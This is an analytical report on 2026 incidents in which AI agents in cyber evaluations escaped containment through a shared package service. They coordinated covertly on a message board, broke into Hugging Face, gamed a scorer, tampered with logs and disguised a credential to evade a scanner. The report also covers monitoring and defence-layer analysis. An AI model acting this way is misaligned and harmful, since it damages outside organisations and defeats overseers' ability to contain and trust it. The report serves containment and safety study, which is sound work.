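The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cyber evaluation with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a piece of software with a known vulnerability and has to build a working attack. Before the test began, OpenAI removed one layer of protection by switching off the filters that block dangerous requests in its products, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities.

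The agents were supposed to work alone, and each run had its own container. OpenAI controlled the network separately, so an agent that broke out of its container would still be blocked from connecting to the internet. To keep agents away from public software registries, OpenAI ran an internal service that could fetch packages for them, using a commercial product called Artifactory. Some other workloads could also read web pages through a centrally controlled cache.

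An agent could contact the package service from inside its container, and the service could connect to the internet. An agent using this route did not have to break through the container or the network block, so the service was the only barrier, although the design looks like two barriers in series. Under Lampson's rule, an unconfined service like this one has to be trustworthy, so its software had to be free of exploitable flaws.

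### Which layers failed and which held

| Layer | What happened | Kind of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on dangerous requests | Off during the test | Deliberate choice |
| Container around each agent | Two agents gained full control of the virtual machine around their containers on 9 July | Not published |
| Block on direct internet connections | Held when an agent tried it | None reported |
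| Package service | Failed repeatedly from May to July | Previously unknown flaws and misuse of a permitted opening |
| Separation between agents | Failed | A shared service that did not keep its users apart |
| Monitoring and response | Raised alerts in June and early July, but OpenAI stopped the runs only after another on 19 July | Human decisions and unclear responsibilities |

The dates confirm that agents did not need to break out of a container to reach the internet. They got online just after midnight on 8 July, a day before the first reported break-out. One of the agents that broke out then tried to connect directly. The network controls blocked that attempt as designed, but they covered only the direct route, and the agent got online through the package service instead.

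The agents found several previously unknown flaws in the package service. OpenAI repaired one in early July, but the agents got through another within days. On 19 July, agents used a recently disclosed Linux kernel flaw to escape one of the service's containers and take over the host machine. A kernel update might have prevented this. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, a container specialist's commentary, says it is unsurprising that flaws can be chained together, but much more surprising how good agents already are at finding such chains.

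In part of the failure, agents left messages for each other on the service without exploiting any flaw, using only the permissions they needed to install packages. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the incident for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, understand that the product was not explicitly designed to isolate one user's activity from another's. OpenAI had assumed that this activity was separated, but none of its components enforced the separation.

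Some boundaries held. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or its products. The agents also took over a customer's application at Modal, a cloud computing company, but Modal says its own platform and isolation remained intact. Agents also replaced trusted test software in the package service with their own version. OpenAI found no evidence that any other run had used it, though that may have been luck rather than the result of a boundary.

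### What happened to Hugging Face

The agents searched the web for Hugging Face credentials that people had exposed by accident, and on 10 July one agent found 14 that allowed changes to the platform. Over the next three days, agents combined stolen credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 production servers that process datasets, gained full control of at least one underlying machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data, including a 731-megabyte file from a user's account.

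The agents gained administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's computing clusters less than 13 hours after they were first able to run code on one server. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's first public notice, which described "tens of thousands of automated actions". The agents also proposed a code change in one private repository, but nobody merged it and it never reached Hugging Face's users.

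Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems by cutting off the intruders on 13 July, six days before OpenAI stopped the evaluation. On 25 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency", including details of the attack for others to study. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

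OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their test questions, but Wijk and colleagues found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check.

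### How many agents took part, and how reliable the counts are

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the evaluation. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6 percent of the agents joined the message board. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90 percent of them soon took part. That rate is weak evidence about agents in general, because these agents had already spent hours cooperating outside the rules.

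The counts seem reliable. Wijk and colleagues traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the runs that wrote them, and concluded that the agents in their data produced well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Wijk's team also had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

They also had only six days on OpenAI's premises and saw almost nothing from before 7 July or after 13 July. They could not run the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their published report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

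There was far too much text for three people to read, so AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, did most of the analysis. The investigators found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. At least 96 transcripts also contained falsified records of actions, all of them apparently small tests.

Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in or the planned remedies. This is the main limitation for judging boundaries, because the account of which layers failed therefore comes largely from OpenAI. Other companies support parts of it. JFrog, which makes Artifactory, worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws, and Hugging Face confirmed that the credentials OpenAI found matched ones stolen from it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack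 on Hugging Face*, notes that Hugging Face published specific evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's report is almost all text and omits the prompt OpenAI gave the agents.

### Eight weeks of warning signs

The break-in followed nearly seven weeks of related activity, and another week passed before OpenAI stopped it. Times in the table are in UTC.

| Date | Signal or event | Response |
|---|---|---|
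| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package service. Around this time, an internal team sees agents exchanging messages and gaining forbidden access | OpenAI describes no intervention |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports an agent scanning the internal network | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out the package service | On 5 July, responders find that agents have administrator control and take it offline |
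| 6 July | A rebuilt service comes online | OpenAI restricts requests and reports a flaw to the maker |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | None |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool reports unusual activity involving the package service's accounts | OpenAI starts stopping the runs five and a half hours later |

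Staff seem to have treated these signals as separate faults. By 27 June, responders had traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and knew that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. A scan is easy to dismiss during a cyber evaluation, because the agent is supposed to behave like an attacker. That may help explain the advice to let the run continue, though OpenAI gives no reason for the advice.

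The signs on 5 July were harder to dismiss. Responders found that agents had created an administrator account and made other unauthorised changes to the service. They closed the route the agents had used and removed a shared credential from new runs. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or understand what the communication meant, even though one internal team had seen it in May and responders had seen it in June.

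Repairing the service protected it against the previous attack, but the same kind of agent still had a similar opening. The evaluation resumed two days after responders had found the compromise, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. Pausing the evaluation until someone had explained why the agents attacked the service might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI also lacked procedures for this sort of event. It says agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. It is only now defining which behaviours require escalation and who can order a stop. Its monitoring of models' written reasoning had focused on internal coding work, so it did not cover most research runs.

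Even after the decisive alert at 12:03 on 19 July, responders did not begin to end the active runs until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets from a store of OpenAI's credentials, took full control of a machine in its cloud and created another administrator account. The first of these events happened at 14:43, according to OpenAI's timeline, so a response within an hour or two could have prevented all three.

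### Detection delays compared

The incidents at AISI and Anthropic, in which agents misused internet connections that were already open, had very different delays.

| Incident | First relevant activity | Discovery | Delay | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, second period of internet access | 8 July | 19 July | 11 days | Security monitoring inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI, break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | A comparison of stolen credentials with Hugging Face |
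| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days | General security monitoring |
| Anthropic, earliest incident in the July report | April | 24 July | About 3 months | A search of old transcripts |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | About 7 months | Preparation of material for METR |

AISI stopped every run within an hour of its alert, but the alert depended on an agent's use of Tor. An agent that had misbehaved over ordinary connections might have continued for longer.

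Anthropic also responded quickly, stopping all its cyber evaluations on the first day of its review. Anthropic writes that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

How OpenAI's delay compares with Anthropic's depends on how it is measured. OpenAI's decisive alert came 54 days after the first unintended internet access on 26 May, but one of its teams had noticed something wrong in May, at about the time it happened. Anthropic's problem was mostly detection, while OpenAI's was at least as much a failure to act on what it had detected. More monitoring would have shortened Anthropic's delay, but at OpenAI it might only have added to the alerts that staff had to interpret.

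Outside organisations could not be relied on to notice when an agent had entered their systems. Hugging Face noticed its intruders, but neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed Claude. Public disclosure worked better, since OpenAI's announcement led directly to Anthropic's discoveries.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a boundary has three layers and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same attempt is

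0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Now suppose that there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of an event that defeats all three together, such as the theft of an administrator's key that controls them all. The chance that the whole boundary fails becomes

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001,

or about 1 in 1,000. The shared cause is ten times rarer than the failure of any one layer, yet it makes the boundary a thousand times weaker.

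A fourth layer with the same weakness would cut the total by only about a tenth of one percent, whereas halving the chance of the shared cause would cut it almost in half. An owner with three decent layers should therefore usually look for weaknesses the layers share before adding another.

Shared causes are also hard to find by testing layers separately. In this example, the shared cause would raise each layer's failure rate from 1 to about 1.1 in 100 attempts, and a tester would need tens of thousands of attempts to notice the difference. Testing the whole boundary is more informative because, by the rule of three, 3,000 attempts without a complete failure would put an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on the combined failure rate.

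Agents that share their progress weaken even independent layers. Suppose 300 agents attack the three layers, each with a 1 in 100 chance against each layer. If every agent has to defeat all three by itself, the chance that any of them gets out is about 3 in 10,000. But if an agent that defeats one layer can leave it open for the others, the group needs only one success against each layer:

(1 − 0.99^300)³ ≈ 0.86.

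The group now gets out 86 percent of the time. This calculation exaggerates what real agents could do, because it assumes that every agent can try every layer and that no success is lost. But it fits what Wijk and colleagues observed, which was that the agents together reached milestones they could not have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

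OpenAI argues that a group of agents facing multiple independent controls "must simultaneously circumvent the full suite of security controls". That is true only if a breach of one layer does not last. On 19 July, agents in a separate run, using a different internal model, found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service. They used it to regain administrator access without repeating the original attack. Owners can make breaches less likely to last by rebuilding environments and replacing their keys between runs, as long as agents cannot store what they have learned somewhere that survives the reset.

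### What OpenAI's layers had in common

The package service had too many roles. It supplied software to many runs, had a path to the internet, let supposedly separate agents communicate and stored test programs that other runs relied on. A flaw in it could therefore weaken the network limit, the separation between agents and the integrity of the tests all at once.

Until early July, many runs also used the same credential for the service. One flaw let agents raise that credential's ordinary rights to administrator rights. Giving each run its own credential would have made it easier to trace an agent's actions and to cut off one run without affecting the others, though it would not have fixed the flaw.

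The service also ran on a cluster that gave access to more powerful accounts. After taking over that cluster on 19 July, agents reached the store of 956 secrets. These included the package service's master keys and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which is meant to detect intruders. OpenAI does not report that agents used the credentials to interfere with monitoring.

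The boundaries were also linked through training, because the internal model had trained during the weeks when agents could use the package service to exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI later found that, in one training run that contributed to the model, attempts to probe its surroundings had become more common and had sometimes been rewarded. The gap in one boundary therefore probably made the model more likely to test the next. An owner who counts the model's good behaviour as a separate layer needs to check that the model did not learn it in an environment with the same gap.

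### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and initially denied all outbound network access to the research containers. It also required every run in that environment to use a microVM and later removed the package service. Responders deleted 22 administrator accounts created by agents and began rebuilding the compromised cluster.

By 23 July, OpenAI had reported the shutdown of all workloads using the internal model's family. It stopped training and running the main model and its derivatives on 25 July. On 29 July it found another version still running with little traffic, so finding every copy of a model can evidently take longer than deciding to stop it.

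The longer-term plan addresses several of the shared causes:

- High-risk code must run in virtual machines, behind one set of network controls at the sandbox and another at the cluster.
- High-risk runs may not reach the internet through another service, except for a cache that specific workflows need.
- Runs and compromised services should be unable to change their own network limits.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach.

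The second set of network controls could have helped in July if it had also covered the package service's own connections. Its value depends on whether the two sets share administrators' accounts, software or settings, which OpenAI does not specify. The cache needs particular care because it is another shared service with a path to the internet, and agents had already used the old cache to write to Hugging Face in May.

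OpenAI is also building automated tests in which its own models repeatedly attack the research environment, because a few unrelated changes can make a safe configuration unsafe. This comes closer to testing the whole boundary than checking each component does. However, a model used as a tester may overlook the same weaknesses every time.

The most specific changes concern response times. Monitors now examine the written reasoning and actions of frontier models during training and evaluation, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an urgent alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. That would roughly match AISI's one-hour response. OpenAI is also working on an automatic stop for when nobody answers.

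OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about their plans. But OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so detecting it is a much easier test than detecting an unfamiliar one. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI had received several alerts before 19 July.

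The company has also strengthened its models' training. In preliminary experiments, the usual instructions and software from its coding product cut the models' tendency to attack out-of-scope systems to less than 1 percent of the original level. This extra layer is useful, but it relies on the model's cooperation. If 700 agents would otherwise have joined an attack, a hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven, and one could be enough to find an opening for others.

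### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face. According to its procedural rules, the Commission can now demand access to a model and its source code for an evaluation, and can fine developers.

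The Commission started with written questions. In September, Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that the Commission had asked selected but unnamed developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations.

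*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) gives more details from that report. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies but said that the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The security questions include whether developers run models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

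It is unclear how far the Act applies to a company's own tests. It exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers both companies' incidents. OpenAI's main model seems to support that argument because it was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI sells it to customers, although the version in the test ran with fewer safeguards. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

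As of early December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. A spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations as early as December, though they could be delayed until January. The Commission wanted to know whether the agents had affected any organisations based in the EU. If it finds a breach of the Act, it can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

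## How boundaries weaken as agents become more capable

A boundary can become less dependable when the agents inside it change, even if its software and settings stay the same. More skilled agents can exploit flaws that weaker ones could not, and more persistent agents spend longer looking for a way out. As the number of runs grows, a rare crossing becomes more likely to happen at least once. Owners may also still rely on assumptions they made about weaker models. These causes reinforce each other but need different remedies. Installing updates, for example, does little to stop an agent that keeps trying after its task has become impossible.

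### Greater skill

On SandboxEscapeBench, the best model's success rate rose from 52 to 84 percent within months, though the later model also had more tokens to use. The containers had the same flaws throughout, but agents could exploit more of them.

Skill also matters when no single flaw is enough to get past a boundary. OpenAI warns that agents can combine vulnerabilities, credentials and permissions into an attack route that people miss when they assess each weakness separately. A network with 20 minor weaknesses has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three. Nearly all of these are useless to an attacker, and a human would have time to check only the most promising. An agent can check many more, so a weakness that the owner reasonably rated as minor may become part of a serious attack.

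### Longer persistence

Two equally skilled agents may differ greatly in how soon they give up. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. During limited use by staff, it also behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed.

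In one evaluation, the model looked for ways to train a small language model in fewer steps for a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but it followed the contest's rules, which ask entrants to post on GitHub. The sandbox blocked outside access, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in it and then published the result. Earlier models had given up on this step.

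OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The leak did no obvious harm, but if it had exposed a company's secret, closing the posting would not have made the secret confidential again. The case also makes the earlier models' clean record weaker evidence that the sandbox was secure, since those models may have just stopped trying.

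OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can stop it. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained them to remember better. When OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other running machines for no good reason and tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, but the trial was short and had few users.

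Agents seem especially likely to look for a way out when they are stuck. Before the July 2026 incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in. These tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

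(93 / 198) / (7 / 700) ≈ 47.

Some of the unsolved tasks may be impossible. Agents probably also worked longer on them, and OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. This makes it hard to separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of time.

The message board began with tasks that agents could not finish. On 8 May, an agent in training needed online files that it could not reach from its sandbox. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, but the agent kept working on it and eventually attacked the package service, without success. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note on the service asking other agents to upload it.

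The agents also kept going after they had found a way to cheat on ExploitGym, spending days trying to make the scorer accept their answer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, reports that they tried to tamper with logs.

Owners can reduce this pressure by giving agents an acceptable way to stop. OpenAI is expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task and then asking for clarification or stopping safely. The way of stopping also has to work. In Anthropic's January incident, Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up eight times, but a misconfiguration kept the task running.

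Agents can also do increasingly long tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. At that doubling rate, 27 hours would become about 270 within a year, or nearly seven working weeks.

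A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an agent keeps running. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these times are best understood as those of a skilled person new to the project, who would be slower than someone who knows it. Longer horizons still put more strain on boundaries, because owners will give agents longer jobs. A model working at its horizon also fails half of its tasks, so it will often get stuck.

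If an agent has a 1 percent chance each hour of finding a way out, its chance over 34 hours, roughly the length of the longest run in Anthropic's incidents, is 1 − 0.99^34, or about 29 percent. The real risk may grow faster if agents look for a way out mainly after they run out of legitimate options.

### More runs

If each of n independent runs has a probability p of a crossing, the chance of at least one crossing is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Anthropic's first review found six crossings in 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, the chance of at least one crossing in 100,000 runs would be

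1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^100,000 ≈ 0.99.

An owner would reach even odds after about 16,300 runs. To keep the chance below 1 percent over 100,000 runs, the rate would have to be about 1 in 10 million. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is that low would take about 30 million clean runs.

The formula assumes that runs are independent, but all six crossings came from Irregular's environments and four hit the same company. The average of 1 in 23,500 probably combines environments that were open with others that were properly sealed, so it isn't an accurate rate for either kind.

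In an invented example, an owner spreads 100,000 runs evenly over 20 environments, each with a 5 percent chance of being misconfigured. In a misconfigured environment, 1 run in 1,175 ends in a crossing. The other environments are sealed and have none. The average rate is again 1 in 23,500, but the chance of at least one crossing is now only about 64 percent, mainly because all 20 environments are sealed 36 percent of the time. When crossings occur, there are nearly seven on average.

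The best remedy also depends on whether crossings are independent or clustered. The owner would have to make every run safer if they were independent, but could prevent them all by checking 20 environments before the work starts if they were clustered.

The rate also leaves out milder crossings, and it could be much higher or lower at another company, depending mostly on how carefully that company sets up and checks its environments.

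### Assumptions made for weaker models

Owners decide how strict a boundary should be by weighing its inconvenience against the danger they expect. OpenAI writes that the controls around its research environment reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. AISI had accepted open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough. Both decisions may have been reasonable when they were made, but a new model can make such a decision wrong without prompting anyone to review it.

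Many controls are designed to check one action at a time and then allow it, block it or ask the user. This works less well when an agent can plan around the controls. In one case, a scanner blocked OpenAI's long-running model from using an access credential. The model disguised the credential so that the scanner would not recognise it, and stated that this was the purpose. OpenAI concludes that each step in a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the result.

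Tests can become outdated in the same way. Anthropic now recognises that a capable agent can be dangerous even where there is nothing sensitive to steal, so an exercise that contains only fictional companies may be riskier than it appears. Its pre-release tests had never included a hacking exercise that had no intended solution within its scope and gave mixed signs of whether it was real.

*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, finds that the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents shared three conditions: some safety filters were off, the agents were not monitored in real time, and they had some path to the internet. These conditions would have mattered less if the models had been able to do little once online.

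IST also asks whether the leading models have crossed a shared capability threshold. The timing of the reports is weak evidence for this, because OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents date back to January and involved six models, so a gradual increase in capability could explain them equally well.

### Configuration mistakes and what they cost

Some security specialists think the focus on capability is misplaced. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, Aviv Nahum, who runs a security company, describes the incidents as "preventable security mistakes" rather than "autonomous rebellion". In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar says they are about containment and argues that the controls that stop a human attacker will also stop an agent.

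This fits Anthropic's incidents well, because the internet connection was already open and Claude used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. It fits OpenAI's incidents less well. People had chosen to give many runs the same credential and to rely on one package service, but the agents also exploited previously unknown flaws.

Even when capability does not cause a mistake, it affects what the mistake costs:

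expected harm = chance of a mistake × chance that an agent finds and uses it × damage if it does.

An agent's capability has little effect on how often people misconfigure a network, but a more capable agent can be more likely to use a misconfiguration and can do more damage with it. If a team halves its mistakes while agents become five times as likely to use one and do twice as much damage, the expected harm is five times higher.

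Anthropic's transcripts show most clearly how persistence weakens a boundary. In the most aggressive of Claude Opus 4.7's four runs, the model took 2,074 actions. It spent about 1,800 of them attacking its intended target before it found the real company with nearly the same name. If the model had given up after 1,000 actions, the same open connection would have done no harm in that run.

Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, found an opening quickly and had committed to its plan by action 67. Carrying out the plan was harder, because the model first had to open an account on the package registry. A less capable model with the same connection might have failed at that step.

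These comparisons are not controlled experiments, and older models can also exploit weak passwords. Specialists are right that checking the connection would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but a company that makes mistakes as often as before should expect them to become more harmful as agents become more capable. McKerchar's advice allows for this, because it is to assume that an agent can reach the whole internet until its owners have shown otherwise. McKerchar also accepts a model's own guardrails as a useful extra layer of protection.

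### Anthropic's replication tests

Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents in simulation to study how willing its models were to cross a boundary. In one test, an automated auditor set up a capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution was outside the stated scope, on a simulated internet. Anthropic counted an action as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. In another test, models could complete ordinary programming tasks only by probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox.

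| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempted escape in ordinary programming work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

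Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. A lack of skill cannot explain the drop, because Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the most capable model in the comparison. Training also affects whether an agent does what its abilities allow at an open boundary.

However, the results do not improve steadily. Four other models, including the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, did better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in the hacking exercise. Anthropic also calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to attempt a sandbox escape, although its chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6.

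Anthropic's simplified version of the Hugging Face attack gives more direct evidence that training matters. The designers kept the technical steps easy so that the test would measure willingness more than skill. None of the eight models in the table attacked the simulated Hugging Face. Researchers also deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged cheating, and it attacked in 38 percent of runs. The ordinary Opus 4.8 never did, so the extra training is the likely cause.

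Clear limits can also change behaviour. In Anthropic's reruns of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model used the real company's site in about 69 percent of runs, counting those where it only read pages. A notice prohibiting access cut this to 23 percent, and a forceful note from the operator cut it to zero.

The simulated rates may still poorly predict behaviour in real use. The auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Anthropic also does not know how often agents meet impossible tasks or unclear permissions in practice.

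In the tests, the models took severely harmful actions only when they treated the situation as fake in some way, and they were right. In 76 percent of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24 percent, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people or organisations it encountered were bots or actors. If models are more careful when they recognise a real system, the tests overstate the danger. But a model may fail to recognise a real system, as when Mythos 5 explained away strong evidence that it was on the real internet, or may act harmfully anyway, as when Opus 4.7 attacked a company it knew was real.

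Whether a model holds back also depends on the situation. Researchers had other models continue the internal research model's transcript from just before it began attacking its target's neighbours. Opus 4.6 held back about 85 percent of the time, while Opus 5 almost never did. The test is limited because each model inherited another model's actions and took only one turn.

Anthropic now includes these scenarios in its standard testing before release. Future models may do well on them because developers have worked on these particular failures, without becoming equally reliable in other situations. This is less of a concern for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before it analysed the incidents.

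The overall risk also rises with the number of agents unless each agent behaves better. If each agent at an open boundary has an independent 33 percent chance of taking a severely harmful action, the chance that at least one of five does so is 1 − 0.67^5, or about 86 percent.

### What defenders gain

More capable models can also strengthen boundaries. Anthropic reported flaws to the seL4 project, and IST notes that Hugging Face relied substantially on its own AI-based defences to detect the July intrusion.

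AI monitors can also help, but their results are uneven. Anthropic estimates that Claude Code's automated check would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions in its incident and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the internal research model's, possibly because that run looked like a normal hacking exercise. A separate monitor that reviews actions afterward flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50 percent when researchers removed the reasoning. A more persuasive model could therefore mislead a monitor that reads its reasoning more easily than one that sees only its actions.

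Searching for flaws always leaves some doubt. If software has 20 flaws and a review has an independent 90 percent chance of finding each one, the chance of finding them all is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. A mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, but the original proof of the seL4 kernel took 11 person-years, which made this approach impractical for most software.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much broader effort with a partner, Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries belong to a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, which means feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs.

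*Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes proofs that cover 239 fuzz-test programs and all inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. The proofs address whether a program will finish normally, without a crash or memory error. Fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of these inputs. At a billion tests per second, trying all 3.4 × 10^38 or so possible 16-byte inputs would take about 10^22 years.

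The guarantees apply to a modelled Linux environment on RISC-V, a processor design that few servers use, and they cover particular uses of each library, not a whole sandbox. A program that never crashes may still grant a request it should refuse. For example, one flaw in OpenAI's package service let it wrongly issue administrator rights, and a no-crash proof would not have ruled that out. To rule it out, someone would have to specify who should receive which rights and prove that the service follows the specification.

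Fixing flaws often takes longer than finding them. A maintainer has to confirm the flaw and write a fix, a supplier has to distribute the fix, and the computer's owner has to install it. If a model reports 300 real flaws in one day and the maintainers can fix ten a week, the last fix arrives after 30 weeks and the average flaw stays open for about 15. Meanwhile, another capable agent may find the same flaws. In the Trail of Bits experiment, GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped from a virtual machine partly through flaws whose fixes had not reached the computer it was on.

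AI companies can reduce this disadvantage by using a new model to search their sandboxes for flaws before they run it widely, and by postponing risky work until they have fixed those flaws. During the search, however, the company has to contain the model with a boundary it has not yet tested against that model.
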